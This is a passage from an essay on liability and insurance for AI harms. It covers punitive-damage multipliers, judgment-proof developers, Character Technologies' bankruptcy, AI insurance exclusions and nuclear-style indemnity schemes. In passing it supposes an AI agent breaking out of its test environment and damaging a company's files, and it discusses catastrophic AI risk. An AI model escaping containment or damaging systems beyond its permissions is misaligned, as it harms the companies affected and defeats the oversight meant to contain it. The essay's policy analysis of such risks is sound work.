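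The developer's best defence is the one the fertiliser makers used, that it sold or gave away a useful material and a criminal turned it into something else. The victim of a voice-cloning fraud may also never learn which model the criminals used, and the people who modified it may be anonymous or have no money. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the California Supreme Court dealt with a similar problem for women harmed by a drug their mothers had taken decades earlier. Since nobody could tell whose pills had been taken, the court let the women collect from each manufacturer according to its share of the market. That approach fits AI models less well because, unlike the pills, they differ in how much they help a criminal.

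European law is clearer about modified products. Under the Product Liability Directive of 2024, a company that substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control becomes liable as its manufacturer. The directive exempts free, open-source software supplied outside commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into a commercial product is liable for defects in the software.

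A duty based on what the developer knew also gives open-weight developers an advantage. OpenAI may have to pay Doe because it could see what her stalker was doing and stop him. Had he used an open-weight model on his own computer, the developer could not have seen or stopped what he did, so she would probably have had no claim against it. A court can correct this only by examining the decision to publish the model, when the developer still controlled it, and asking whether the safeguards were likely to survive retraining. That is close to asking whether the activity was worth undertaking at all, a question that judges in negligence cases usually avoid.

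## Damages, and harms larger than the company can pay

A bystander who wins in court collects only what the jury awards and the developer can pay. The developer's incentive depends on its average payment across everyone it hurts, including people who never sue. In the earlier example, society does best when the developer spends $30 million on safety and $20 million of harm remains. The next table shows, in millions of dollars, the developer's cheapest choice if victims collect only part of their losses.

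| Share of harm that victims collect | Safety spending, strict liability | Harm that remains | Safety spending, negligence | Harm that remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 30 | 20 | 30 | 20 |
| 50% | 20 | 35 | 30 | 20 |
| 40% | 10 or 20 | 60 or 35 | 30 | 20 |
| 30% | 10 | 60 | 10 | 60 |
| 20% | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |

At 30%, a developer under strict liability that spent $30 million would expect to pay $6 million in damages, for a total of $36 million. If it spent $10 million, it would expect to pay $18 million in damages, for a total of $28 million. Under negligence, meeting the standard would cost it $30 million. The $28 million total is still lower, so it would again spend $10 million and pay the damages.

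Negligence stays more effective at first because a developer that meets the standard of care owes nothing for the harm that remains. But once victims collect less than a third of their losses, the developer's spending drops abruptly from $30 million to $10 million.

The chance of payment varies a great deal between harms. The family of someone who died by suicide and left months of chat logs may well have a better than one-in-three chance, while a patient whose chatbot got his dose slightly wrong has almost none.

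### Multiplying the damages

Polinsky and Shavell proposed a correction in *Punitive Damages* (1998). Let h be the harm, p the chance that the developer has to pay for it, and D the damages when it does pay. The developer pays p × D on average, so the court should set D at h/p to make the average payment equal the harm. Of this, h is compensatory damages and the rest is punitive.

In the earlier example of a $1 million injury, half of the victims sued and only one in five of all victims proved a case, so the multiplier is five. A family that proved its case would receive $5 million, and the developer would pay $1 million on average for each injury.

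On this reasoning, punitive damages should be highest for harm that usually goes unnoticed. Polinsky and Shavell thought they were unjustified for the *Exxon Valdez* spill, because Exxon had no real chance of escaping liability. Juries instead tend to award the most for conduct that shocks them. The Tesla verdict in Miami was about 1.9 times the victims' losses, which would be the right total if carmakers paid for about half of such crashes.

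Multiplying damages to make up for a low chance of payment also raises that chance, because larger awards lead more victims to sue. If damages of $5 million for each $1 million of harm lead 80% of victims to sue instead of 50%, the chance of payment rises from 20% to 32%, and the developer pays $1.6 million on average for each $1 million of harm. A court would have to lower the multiplier as more people sued. Some states weaken the incentive to sue by taking part of the award. Georgia takes 75% of punitive damages in product liability cases, after deducting a share of the legal costs.

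Few AI plaintiffs will get punitive damages. California requires clear and convincing evidence of fraud, oppression or malice, which includes knowingly disregarding other people's safety. The state also doesn't allow punitive damages on relatives' wrongful death claims. After a suicide, punitive damages are available only through the survival action, which an adult user's arbitration clause may keep from reaching a jury.

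The Constitution also limits punitive damages. In *BMW v. Gore* (1996), an Alabama doctor discovered that BMW had repainted his car before selling it to him as new, which made it worth about $4,000 less. The jury added $4 million in punitive damages, or about $4,000 for each of the roughly 1,000 repainted cars BMW had sold across the country. An award of that size would make BMW bear roughly the full cost of the harm if no other buyer ever sued. Alabama's Supreme Court halved the award, and the US Supreme Court held that even $2 million was grossly excessive, partly because Alabama couldn't punish BMW for sales in other states where they were legal.

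In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few awards will be constitutional if the punitive damages are ten or more times the compensatory damages. Punitive damages of nine times the loss can still make a developer bear the full cost of the harm if one victim in ten collects, because the developer pays that victim ten times the loss in total. The Court also allowed for higher ratios when an injury is hard to detect.

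The larger obstacle is a limit on what a jury may punish. In *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), an Oregon jury had awarded a smoker's widow $821,000 in compensatory damages and $79.5 million in punitive damages. The Supreme Court held that a jury may consider harm to other people when it judges how reprehensible a company's conduct was, but may not punish the company directly for that harm. Polinsky and Shavell's multiplier would make the company pay for harm to victims who didn't sue, so a lawyer who openly asked a jury to apply it would invite an appeal.

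### A company worth less than the harm

Multiplying damages doesn't help if the company can't pay for the harm itself. In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), Shavell analysed an injurer who could cause more harm than he can pay for. Such an injurer treats any loss larger than his assets as if it were equal to them, so he takes too little care and does too much of the risky activity.

Suppose a model has a 1-in-1,000 chance of doing $500 billion of harm, its developer is worth $100 billion, and a $200 million precaution would halve the chance. The precaution avoids $250 million of expected harm, so society is $50 million better off if the developer takes it. But the developer can lose no more than $100 billion, so its expected loss is $100 million and the precaution saves it only $50 million. The developer therefore won't take the precaution, and larger jury awards wouldn't change this because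 it couldn't pay them.

Under strict liability, only a developer worth at least $400 billion would take the precaution. Under a clear negligence standard, one worth $200 billion would take it, because doing so would mean it owed nothing even if the disaster happened. Shavell also found that a shortage of assets weakens incentives less under negligence than under strict liability.

A company's market value overstates what victims could collect. Most of a young AI company's value comes from profits that investors expect it to make later, and a disaster would destroy much of that value before any plaintiff reached court. The company can also run its most dangerous work through a subsidiary with few assets, and courts rarely make a parent company pay for its subsidiary's torts. Suing a richer partner can help. Megan Garcia sued Google along with Character Technologies, which gave Google a reason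 to care about the safety of a business it didn't own.

Investors get little information about these risks. Under American accounting rules, a listed company must record a loss from a lawsuit once the loss is probable and the company can estimate it, and must disclose a loss that is reasonably possible. While a type of lawsuit is new, lawyers can honestly say that they can't estimate the loss. Meta warned investors in October 2025 that trials over young users might lead to a material loss, but gave no figure. Five months later, juries in two states awarded a total of about $380 million against it. Privately owned companies generally don't have to publish even this much. A company in bankruptcy has to disclose more.

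### The bankruptcy of Character Technologies

Character Technologies filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026. Under Chapter 11, a company keeps operating while a judge supervises the sale of its assets or a plan to pay its debts. Mint's *AI startup with 12 million users faces bankruptcy* reports that the company listed its assets and its liabilities at $50 million to $100 million each.

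No verdict caused Character.AI's bankruptcy. The company had already reached preliminary settlements with five of the families who had sued it, according to CNA's *US states seek children's data protections in Character.AI bankruptcy*. It was losing $8 million to $9 million a month, which it blamed on legal expenses and the price of computing power and AI staff. Income from advertising and subscriptions fell far short of those costs, so the company might well have failed without any lawsuits, but the lawsuits made it harder to rescue. Its investment banker had approached 28 possible buyers, who liked the product and its users but saw the legal and regulatory trouble as a serious obstacle, according to National Law Review's *From Chatbots to Chapter 11* (2026).

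The filing halts any suit against the company by a family that hasn't settled. The family can file a claim in the bankruptcy, but it ranks with the other ordinary creditors, behind secured lenders and the lawyers and bankers who run the process. A family with an unpaid settlement would be in much the same position unless an insurer paid it. Google isn't bankrupt, so the halt doesn't automatically protect it. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026) reports that Google joined Character Technologies in settling several suits in early 2026.

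The company proposes two sales. Disney would pay $20 million for a permanent, non-exclusive licence to the technology. Smirks and Pangs, a new company backed by a venture fund, would pay $24.7 million in cash for the app and the business, according to CNA's *Character.ai to sell app and ongoing business for $24.7 million cash*. If creditors had only this $44.7 million to share, it would cover at most 89% of debts of $50 million, or 45% of debts of $100 million, before the costs of the bankruptcy. The New Mexico jury's $375 million award against Meta was more than eight times the combined price of the two sales.

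Much of the company's value had already gone elsewhere. Google licensed its technology and rehired its founders in August 2024, two months before Garcia sued. Press reports put that deal at about $2.7 billion, much of it for the company's investors and staff. In September 2026, Disney began hiring the remaining staff. Realtid's *Disney tog 66 av 86 anställda*, relaying Reuters, reports that 66 of the 86 employees moved and that Disney expects to pay them $180 million over three years. Disney would pay nine times as much for the people as for the licence. Creditors can't seize an engineer's skills, and an AI company can lose most of its value without selling anything when its engineers leave. Bankruptcy courts can reverse some transfers that a failing company makes for too little in return, but employees are free to change jobs.

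Character Technologies wants to sell its assets "free and clear of all liens, claims, interests, and encumbrances", according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). The buyers would not inherit the old lawsuits. This may hurt victims less than it seems, because a buyer who expected to inherit the claims would pay less, and the sale price goes to the creditors. But owners who know they can sell their technology free of old claims have less reason to prevent the harm that leads to those claims.

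A buyer is still liable for its own conduct. If Smirks and Pangs runs a chatbot that encourages a child to harm himself next year, his parents can sue it. People who were hurt earlier but don't know it yet are in a weaker position. General Motors sold its business to a new company in its 2009 bankruptcy without properly notifying the owners of cars with a dangerous ignition switch, and a federal appeals court later held that the sale order couldn't block their claims. A user slowly harmed by a chatbot might make the same argument, but he would have to show that Character Technologies should have known about people like him. According to Rijo (2026), in *Judge to overrule 40 states' objections to Character.ai's Disney sale rules*, an early draft of the sale rules would have treated a creditor's failure to object as consent, but the company removed that paragraph.

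Bankruptcy interferes less with safety rules than with compensation. A state can still ask a court to stop a dangerous practice, though it can't collect money damages from the bankrupt company. In *Penn Terra v. Department of Environmental Resources* (1984), a federal appeals court let Pennsylvania enforce a clean-up order against a bankrupt company even though the work would use up money meant for creditors. If Character.AI went bankrupt, a state could similarly make it check its users' ages, but the cost would reduce the money available to the injured families.

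The judge didn't approve the releases from liability that Disney and the former employees had negotiated, though he may consider them later. In *Harrington v. Purdue Pharma* (2024), which concerned the family that owned the maker of the painkiller OxyContin, the Supreme Court held that a bankruptcy plan can't cancel victims' claims against people who aren't bankrupt unless the victims agree. That protects a victim's family that wants to sue a founder or executive of a bankrupt company.

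As of early December, the judge had not approved either sale. Attorneys general who oppose the sales asked on 3 December to delay the hearing by seven days, according to *State AGs Seek Delay Of Character.AI's Ch. 11 Sale Hearing* (Geoghegan, 2026). Smirks and Pangs has agreed not to take the accounts or data of users under 18.

### Charging for disasters before they happen

Character Technologies had trouble paying for a few injuries. Weil worries about harms that no company could pay for, including human extinction and disasters that would leave no working courts, after which nobody could sue. He proposes making developers pay for the risk of such a disaster when something smaller goes wrong.

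Suppose a developer releases a model with a 10% chance of causing a $20 million accident and a 1-in-100,000 chance of causing a $10 trillion disaster. The expected cost of the disaster is $100 million, but the developer could never pay for the disaster itself. If the accident happens, the court therefore adds $1 billion in punitive damages, which is the $100 million divided by the 10% chance of the accident. On average, the developer pays $2 million for the risk of the accident and $100 million for the risk of the disaster, which together equal the expected harm of releasing the model.

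Weil's multiplier uses the same arithmetic as Polinsky and Shavell's, but theirs makes a company pay for harm it did to people who didn't sue, while Weil's makes it pay for harm that hasn't happened.

Weil would also set high punitive damages when the measures that would have prevented the accident would also have made the possible disaster much less likely. The damages might well be large if an agent broke out of its test environment and damaged a company's files, since better containment would also help against worse escapes. They would be small or zero if a model got a drug dose wrong.

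The court also has to decide how large a harm must be before the developer can't pay for it. In his article, Weil set this limit at $1 trillion, far above the roughly $10 billion at which he thinks current insurance policies stop. He told AXRP that courts should start with a low limit and raise it for a developer that proves it can insure more. A developer with a $100 billion policy would then owe punitive damages only for risks of harm above $100 billion.

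#### Constitutional limits

The $1 billion punitive award in Weil's example conflicts with the Supreme Court's rulings because it is 50 times the $20 million loss. If a court allowed punitive damages of nine times the loss, the developer would pay a total of $200 million after an accident. Averaged over the chance of an accident, that is $20 million, less than a fifth of the expected harm.

A plaintiff could rely on *TXO Production v. Alliance Resources* (1993), in which the Court upheld $10 million in punitive damages on a loss of $19,000. An oil company had tried to cheat another company out of royalties worth millions, and the justices considered how much it would have taken had it succeeded. They quoted the example of a man who fires into a crowd and breaks only a pair of glasses, for which a jury may award far more than the price of the glasses.

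But the Court explained in *Philip Morris* that the potential harm that counts is harm to the plaintiff. If an agent damages one company's files, a court could not count the millions of people a worse failure might have killed, and Weil's proposal depends almost entirely on counting them.

Weil thinks legislatures are more likely than courts to drop the requirement of malice or recklessness for punitive damages, but they would still be bound by the constitutional limits on those damages. They could instead impose a fine paid to the state. The Constitution also forbids excessive fines, but the Supreme Court compares a fine with the gravity of the offence rather than with one plaintiff's loss, which might leave more room for a charge based on risk.

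#### Estimating a risk that nobody has seen

The $1 billion figure depends on the 1-in-100,000 chance, which no one can measure, and AI researchers' estimates differ by more than a factor of 100. If the jury believed an expert who put the chance at 1 in 1 million, the award would be $100 million. If it believed one who put it at 1 in 10,000, the award would be $10 billion.

Weil replied on AXRP that juries already put a price on pain and suffering, which is also impossible to measure. They would have to estimate how risky the people who released this model should have thought it was, not the chance that AI in general destroys humanity. The way the model failed would be evidence of how risky it should have seemed. He thinks rough estimates are good enough as long as juries aren't consistently too high or too low, because a developer decides how careful to be based on what it expects to pay.

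His reply is persuasive when the developer is rich but less so when it might not be able to pay. Suppose half of juries would award $100 million and half $1.9 billion, so the average award is the correct $1 billion. A developer that can pay only $1 billion would pay $550 million on average, because bankruptcy limits what it pays when the award is too high, but it still benefits when the award is too low. Juries may also be biased in one direction. They see only models that have failed, and people who know that an accident happened tend to think it was more predictable than it was.

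#### Hiding the warning signs

A developer that pays heavily for small accidents has a reason to prevent them, but not necessarily to prevent disasters. Suppose the developer in Weil's example expects to pay $102 million, all of it in lawsuits over small accidents. A $10 million filter would halve the chance of a small accident but do nothing about the disaster. Spending $40 million on better training would halve the chance of both. Either would cut the developer's expected payments by $51 million, so it buys the filter. The filter avoids only $1 million of expected harm, while the training would have avoided $51 million. The filter also makes it less likely that anyone notices the danger before the disaster.

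Weil recognises the danger, and his rule addresses it by tying punitive damages to the relation between the accident and the disaster. If the cheapest way to prevent the accident was a filter that would not have prevented the disaster, the punitive damages should be small. Developers would then have no reason to buy filters just to avoid large awards. But the jury has to work out which precautions would have prevented a disaster that never happened, and the developer's best argument will be that the accident was unrelated to any worse harm.

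A developer can also settle. If it faced a possible $1 billion award, it would gladly pay a victim who lost $20 million several times that amount to settle confidentially. The victim keeps the money and has no reason to insist on a public trial. The developer still pays something for the risk, but perhaps far less than Weil intended.

#### If there are no small accidents

Weil concedes that his proposal works badly if developers expect few warning accidents before a disaster. The smaller the chance of such an accident, the larger the award has to be. With a 1% chance, the punitive damages in his example would be $10 billion, about the most he thinks a company can insure. With a 0.1% chance, they would be $100 billion, and the developer would again be unable to pay.

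Even a small risk of human extinction raises the same problem. American regulators value a life at about $10 million, so the deaths of eight billion people would be an $80 quadrillion loss, even if future generations count for nothing. A one-in-a-million chance of that is an expected loss of $80 billion. Weil wants a developer whose model poses such a risk to wait six months if better tools for examining the model are on the way, and the delay would usually cost much less than $80 billion. But if the chance of a related accident is 10%, then to make the developer's expected damages equal $80 billion, the court would have to award $800 billion when the accident happens, which few companies could pay.

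The proposal therefore suits mid-sized disasters that are likely to follow smaller failures of the same kind, such as agents breaking into increasingly important systems. Even for these, it would have an effect only once developers believed that juries would make such awards, and no court has made one so far.

### Making rivals pay the rest

Another way to deal with a judgment-proof developer is shared residual liability. Under this proposal, the developer that caused the harm pays until its money runs out, and the other companies that build advanced AI split the rest.

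Suppose five developers are each worth $100 billion, and one of them has a model with a 1-in-1,000 chance of doing $500 billion of harm. If the disaster happens, each of the five pays $100 billion. The $200 million precaution that halves the chance still saves the developer only $50 million in expected payments, but it now saves each rival $50 million too. Together the five companies save $250 million, so they gain by paying for the precaution jointly.

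The proposal gives the developer no more reason to be careful, because the developer can still lose only $100 billion. It works only by giving rivals a reason to watch the developer, share safety methods with it, and complain to regulators when it takes shortcuts on safety. Rivals know far more about AI than any court does, and would recognise a reckless test sooner than a jury.

Financial markets already use something similar. Members of a clearing house, which guarantees their trades, pay into a fund that covers the losses if one of them can't pay. In 2018 a Norwegian electricity trader's bets failed, and other members of the Nasdaq clearing house in Stockholm lost about €107 million from their fund. The limits on members' bets hadn't been strict enough, even though the members had an interest in strict limits on each other.

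AI developers would find it harder than traders do to watch each other. A clearing house can calculate each member's losses every day, but there is no such measure of a model's danger. To judge that danger, a rival would need to see test results and training methods, which are among a developer's most valuable secrets. If the five companies agreed to delay a release for safety, someone might accuse them of breaking antitrust law, which forbids competitors to agree to hold back products. Each of the four rivals might also refuse to contribute to the precaution, hoping the other three would pay.

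The proposal would also make careful companies pay for harm caused by careless ones. If a start-up with $50 million released a dangerous model, companies that had no say in its decisions would have to pay all the damages. Those companies would demand rules on who may build advanced models, partly for safety and partly to keep out competitors. If the law applied only to the largest developers, smaller and foreign ones would escape it. If it covered all developers, American courts would struggle to collect from those with no assets in the United States.

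The rivals would also have to pay when they might be least able to. Trout's comparison with Three Mile Island suggests that a serious accident would hurt the whole industry's reputation. If each rival's value fell from $100 billion to $50 billion after the disaster, the five companies could pay at most $300 billion of the $500 billion in harm, and paying that much would bankrupt all of them. The victims would bear the remaining $200 billion.

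## Insurance between the developer and the victim

Defendants rarely pay all the damages themselves. Trout cites an estimate that liability insurers make 90% of all payments to tort victims. A developer with liability insurance pays a premium every year, and the insurer pays the victims. How careful the developer is then depends on whether safety work lowers its premium.

### Flat premiums and risk-based premiums

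In the earlier example, a developer that pays for all the harm it causes spends $30 million on safety, and $20 million of expected harm remains. Suppose an insurer covers that harm for a flat premium of $20 million. Once insured, the developer saves nothing by spending on safety, so it stops. Expected harm rises to $100 million, and the insurer loses $80 million on average. Economists call this loss of care moral hazard. An insurer that expects it will charge $100 million, twice the $50 million the developer would have paid for safety and harm without insurance.

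Both sides would gain from a premium that depends on the developer's safety effort. If the insurer could see all of that effort and set the premium equal to the remaining harm, the developer would spend $30 million on safety and $20 million on the premium. If each $10 million of harm avoided lowered the premium by only $5 million, the developer would stop at $20 million of safety spending, just as it would if victims collected only half their losses.

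Besides setting a price, an insurer can set a deductible, which leaves part of each loss with the developer. It can also audit the developer, make cover depend on particular safeguards, and refuse to pay if the developer ignored them. Before renewing OpenAI's policy, an insurer that expected to pay for deaths like Adam Raine's could have asked whether anyone acted on the company's monitor's alarms, whereas a court would ask only after someone had died.

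Insurance can make a judgment-proof company more careful. Suppose a start-up worth $5 billion has a 1-in-1,000 chance of doing $20 billion of harm, and an $8 million precaution would halve that chance. Without insurance, the start-up's expected loss is $5 million, so the precaution saves it only $2.5 million. If the law required it to insure the whole $20 billion, the precaution would cut its premium from $20 million to $10 million, and it would take the precaution. It would not buy that policy voluntarily, because the policy would cost $20 million and save it an expected loss of only $5 million.

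In the early 2000s, Texas began to require oil and gas producers to buy bonds, a form of insurance, against environmental damage. The economist Judson Boomhower found that about 6% of producers, mostly small ones with poor environmental records, left the business and that pollution fell.

### What insurers cover in 2026

Most business insurance policies don't mention AI and therefore probably cover it, but insurers are now adding exclusions. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced three for generative AI. According to National Law Review's *The AI Exclusion Wave*, the broadest removes coverage for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation, from a general liability policy. Another removes coverage only for personal and advertising injury. The third removes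 bodily injury and property damage from the policy's products coverage, which a company would need if a chatbot it sold hurt someone.

Some insurers have gone further, such as W.R. Berkley, which wrote an exclusion for claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI. A business could therefore lose its cover because a complaint alleges that AI was used. But National Law Review's *Insurance When AI Agents Are the Decision-Makers* notes that a definition broad enough to include predictive text can be challenged as ambiguous, and courts read ambiguous wording against the insurer.

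The most detailed account of insurers' retreat from AI is *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), by the Washington think tank CSIS. It reports that more than 60 insurance groups have applied to use AI exclusions and that state regulators have approved over 80% of the requests. According to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic's IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*, insurers had filed 2,369 generative AI exclusions for general liability policies in 49 states by mid-2026. But a filing only gives an insurer permission to use an exclusion, and AIG, for example, says it has no current plans to do so. *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026) describes exclusions already in force, while Bloomberg Law calls their rollout limited. Both can be right, because thousands of policies are a small share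 of the millions that American businesses hold.

CSIS reproduces a table showing whether eight kinds of business insurance cover 14 AI risks. It marks 90 of the 112 combinations as excluded, nine as limited and 13 as available. These counts make the gap in coverage look larger than it is, because a business needs only one policy that covers each risk. Employment insurance, for example, isn't meant to cover patent disputes. Coverage for bodily injury is still available under general and product liability policies, at least where the insurer hasn't added an exclusion.

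Specialist insurers offer some explicit cover for AI. Armilla covers up to $25 million per customer, and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, Trout's employer, covers up to $50 million. The Underwriting Company requires its customers to pass a certification with quarterly tests by outsiders, so its policies come closest to risk-based insurance. Cowbell will sell a policy to small and medium-sized American businesses from January 2027, and it may pay for bodily injury, according to National Law Review's *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow as AI Agents Create New Risks*. But Bloomberg Law found that some AI policies cover only a named model used for its declared purpose, and others exclude systems that the customer can't explain, which could rule out almost any large language model.

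The largest developers mostly carry their own risk. OpenAI reportedly has up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks, and Anthropic agreed to pay a $1.5 billion copyright settlement from its own funds. This isn't necessarily bad for safety, because a rich company that pays its own damages has no moral hazard. Insurance exclusions do more harm further down the supply chain. A small clinic whose chatbot injures a patient may have neither insurance nor money, which leaves the patient to pursue the developer with whatever claim he has.

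Insurers have two good reasons to be cautious about covering AI. They can't see how a customer uses it, so they can't tell careful customers from careless ones. They also fear that one flaw will hurt many customers at once. Suppose 10,000 businesses each have a 1% chance of a $1 million loss in a year. If their accidents are unrelated, about 100 will happen and hardly ever more than 130, so an insurer with $130 million can almost always pay. If they all use the same model and lose money only when it fails, the insurer faces a 1% chance of a $10 billion bill.

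CSIS proposes four remedies:

- The National Institute of Standards and Technology would keep a database of AI incidents, so that insurers could estimate how often losses happen. Companies would report most incidents voluntarily and anonymously, but would have to report severe ones in health care and critical infrastructure.
- State insurance regulators would agree on how broad exclusions should be, and would make insurers say whether each policy covers AI.
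- Governments would license independent organisations to check AI systems against published standards.
- Congress would prepare a federal backstop for catastrophes.

The database is the most useful of these for safety, because insurers can't match premiums to risk until somebody has measured it. Licensed verifiers could help too, but Weil objects that developers would choose and pay them, as banks chose and paid the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. CSIS answers that the verifiers would need a licence and couldn't own shares in the companies they check. That removes some conflicts of interest, but a verifier that fails too many customers will still lose business. Fathom, the non-profit that developed the idea of these verifiers, paid for the CSIS paper.

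The law professors Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey think the alarm is exaggerated. They point out that existing policies already pay some AI claims, and they expect a separate market to develop, as one did for cyber insurance. CSIS replies that the cyber market took about 20 years to mature.

### When insurers make companies safer

Trout argues that buying insurance reduces harm, despite moral hazard, only if something is already distorting the company's incentives, since an insurer can't improve on a company that already takes the right amount of care. The insurer must also have the means and a reason to correct the distortion.

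Apart from the judgment-proof problem, he finds several distortions that insurance could correct. A founder who thinks a disaster is impossible still has to pay a premium set by someone less optimistic. A manager who expects to leave in three years can ignore an accident that may be ten years away, but still has to budget for this year's premium. A company that expects the government to rescue it after a disaster has less reason to prevent one, unless it has to pay for the risk in advance.

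Insurers could also pay for research that developers neglect because rivals can copy it. In the earlier example, no company would fund the $30 million safety method alone. A single insurer covering all five companies would save $60 million in claims, so it could pay for the method, provided that premiums didn't fall immediately. American car insurers have done something similar since 1959 by funding an institute that now crash-tests cars and publishes the ratings.

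The race to launch first is harder for insurance to correct. If the premium equals the damages a developer would otherwise expect to pay, the developer faces the same choice between safety and speed as it would without insurance. But an insurer has no stake in which of its customers launches first, and it can still set a minimum safety standard by refusing to cover any developer that falls below it.

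But insurers also compete with each other, and one that asks fewer questions and charges less will win customers, at least until the claims arrive. In a 2025 study that CSIS discusses, the law professor Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who studies cybersecurity policy, concluded that this happened with cyber insurance. Insurers competed on price and breadth of cover, enforced their security requirements inconsistently, and routinely reimbursed ransom payments, which arguably financed the criminals. CSIS blames the lack of verification and shared data. Better data would help, but insurers would still be tempted to undercut stricter rivals.

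Trout proposes removing the competition instead, through a law that makes the leading AI developers insure against catastrophes and encourages them to use a single specialised insurer. Ideally this would be a mutual, which is owned by its customers. The law would also ban pure captives, which are subsidiaries that insure only their parent company. With a captive, the premium never leaves the group and no outsider examines the risk. OpenAI and Anthropic have both reportedly considered setting one up.

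A monopoly insurer could overcharge, and one owned by the developers could be too lenient with them. Trout's employer might also gain from such a law. Trout himself sees little for insurers to correct in ordinary accidents, such as a chatbot giving a customer bad advice, because customers and lawsuits already put some pressure on the developer. He also doubts that insurance would do much to solve the judgment-proof problem at the richest companies, because he estimates that no company can buy more than about $20 billion of cover, and Google or Microsoft could pay that much themselves.

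### Paying twice for the same injury

Insurance also bears on the choice between strict liability and negligence. Many scholars favour strict liability for AI companies because victims can seldom prove what was wrong with an opaque model. In *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* (2026), Geistfeld, who is leading the American Law Institute's project on AI liability, argues that strict liability could leave victims worse off because many already have health insurance or other cover. If the developer also has to insure against their injuries, its customers pay for insurance twice, through their own premiums and through the price of the product.

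Suppose a service injures only its own customers, and their own insurance covers their injuries. Under negligence, the developer spends $20 per customer on safety, and each customer suffers $35 of expected harm, a total of $55. Under strict liability, the developer spends $30 and the harm falls to $20, a total of $50. But if only about half the money in the liability system reaches victims, as the old estimates suggest, paying out that $20 costs another $20 in legal and administrative expenses. The total is then $70, and the customers would have been better off under negligence. Health insurance has overheads too, but they are much smaller.

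The strongest reply comes from a 1990 article, cited by Trout, in which Jon Hanson and Kyle Logue argued that the insurance consumers buy for themselves probably makes product accidents worse. Health insurers charge a customer the same whichever chatbot he uses, which weakens the market pressure on developers to make their chatbots safer. Without that pressure, a developer might spend nothing on safety if victims can seldom sue it successfully. In the example, the total would then be $100 per customer, and strict liability would be better even with its overhead.

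The dispute therefore depends on how careful AI developers would be without strict liability, which nobody has measured. Geistfeld says that strict liability harms victims only if its safety benefit is smaller than the extra cost of insurance. His argument is strongest for modest injuries to customers. It is weaker for deaths, because health insurance doesn't compensate a family for losing a parent or child. It is weakest for bystanders, who can collect damages without having paid a higher price for the product.

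Courts could also reduce the duplication without giving up strict liability. If a victim's health insurer recovers its costs from the developer, as many policies already allow, the victim isn't paid twice and the developer still pays for the harm, though this doesn't remove the legal costs of the claim.

### The nuclear model

Private insurers were unwilling to carry the whole risk of the first commercial nuclear power plants. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which now divides the cost of an accident into layers. Each operator buys private insurance, currently $500 million per site. If an accident costs more, every operator in the country owes a share of the excess, up to a limit. Congress decides what to do about anything beyond that.

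In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, Trout (2024) proposes adapting this system to events in which AI causes a catastrophe or easily could have. The developer would be strictly liable and nobody else would be liable, which would reduce litigation and keep several insurers from having to cover the same event. The developer would have to carry insurance, and the law would cap its liability well above what it could pay itself. Trout suggests that a cap much above $200 billion would make developers do less without making them more careful.

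Insurers would set the price of liability cover. In the nuclear industry, a single pool, American Nuclear Insurers, sells this cover. Accidents are too rare to base premiums on past losses alone, so the pool also uses models of how a reactor might fail and sends engineers to inspect the plants. The operators also monitor each other through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which they founded after Three Mile Island. When one utility ignored warnings, the institute took them to the company's board and the federal regulator, and the chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs. This is the best evidence that companies will police each other when one company's accident could hurt them all.

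AI developers would have the same reasons to improve, but the nuclear insurance model doesn't transfer easily. Trout later put the limit of commercial insurance at $20 billion, so someone else would have to cover most of the liability under a $200 billion cap. Making only the developer liable would also remove the deployer's reason to take care. CSIS points out that everyone knows where the roughly one hundred American reactors are, whereas thousands of unrelated businesses may use the same AI model. After a failure, lawyers could argue for years about which losses counted. Merck and its insurers fought over whether an act-of-war exclusion applied to $1.4 billion of losses from a 2017 cyberattack, and they settled only in 2024.

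The backstop that CSIS proposes keeps the layered structure. In one sketch it cites, private insurance covers about the first $500 million of losses, an industry fund in the low tens of billions of dollars comes next, and the government covers losses beyond that. CSIS would wait for loss data before setting the amounts. If every developer paid the same share regardless of its safety record, the industry fund would encourage safety much less than private insurance would.

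### A government indemnity with a fee for risk

When a loss is too large for any insurer, the government usually ends up paying for part of it. In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, Trout (2024) proposes that developers pay for that protection in advance. A developer would owe a fee each time it trained a model above a certain size, and the government would cover the losses from a disaster. No one would be left to compensate after human extinction, so for that risk the fee would work as a tax.

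The government would estimate how much damage each kind of disaster would do, and a regular survey of experts, including the developers, would supply the probabilities. If the experts put the chance of a $10 trillion disaster at 1 in 100,000, the fee would be $100 million. A developer that convinced them it had halved the chance would save $50 million. Unlike Weil's punitive damages, the fee doesn't depend on a smaller accident happening first.

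Developers would want to understate the danger, so Trout suggests calculating each developer's fee without using its own answer. He would also pay respondents by a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum. Each expert gives an estimate and predicts what the others will say, and he earns more if his estimate turns out to be more common than the group predicted. In theory, each expert does best by answering honestly if he expects most of the others to do so. But if every expert honestly misjudges the risk in the same way, the fee will still be wrong.

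The design of the fee matters just as much. Trout criticises the old federal fees for nuclear indemnity because they depended only on a plant's maximum power output, which gave operators no reason to run the plant more safely. He recommends a fee based on the computing power used in training, adjusted for the efficiency of the algorithms. That fee has much the same defect unless the survey also covers each developer's safeguards. It would encourage developers to train smaller models, which reduces the activity level, but it wouldn't reward them for making a large model safer.

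The money would go to safety research through a matching scheme that favours projects with many backers. Each project would receive the square of the sum of the square roots of its contributions. If five developers each gave $1 million, the project would receive $25 million, of which the government would pay $20 million. If one developer gave $5 million alone, the government would add nothing. This would give developers a reason to fund work that helps them all.

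### Catastrophe bonds

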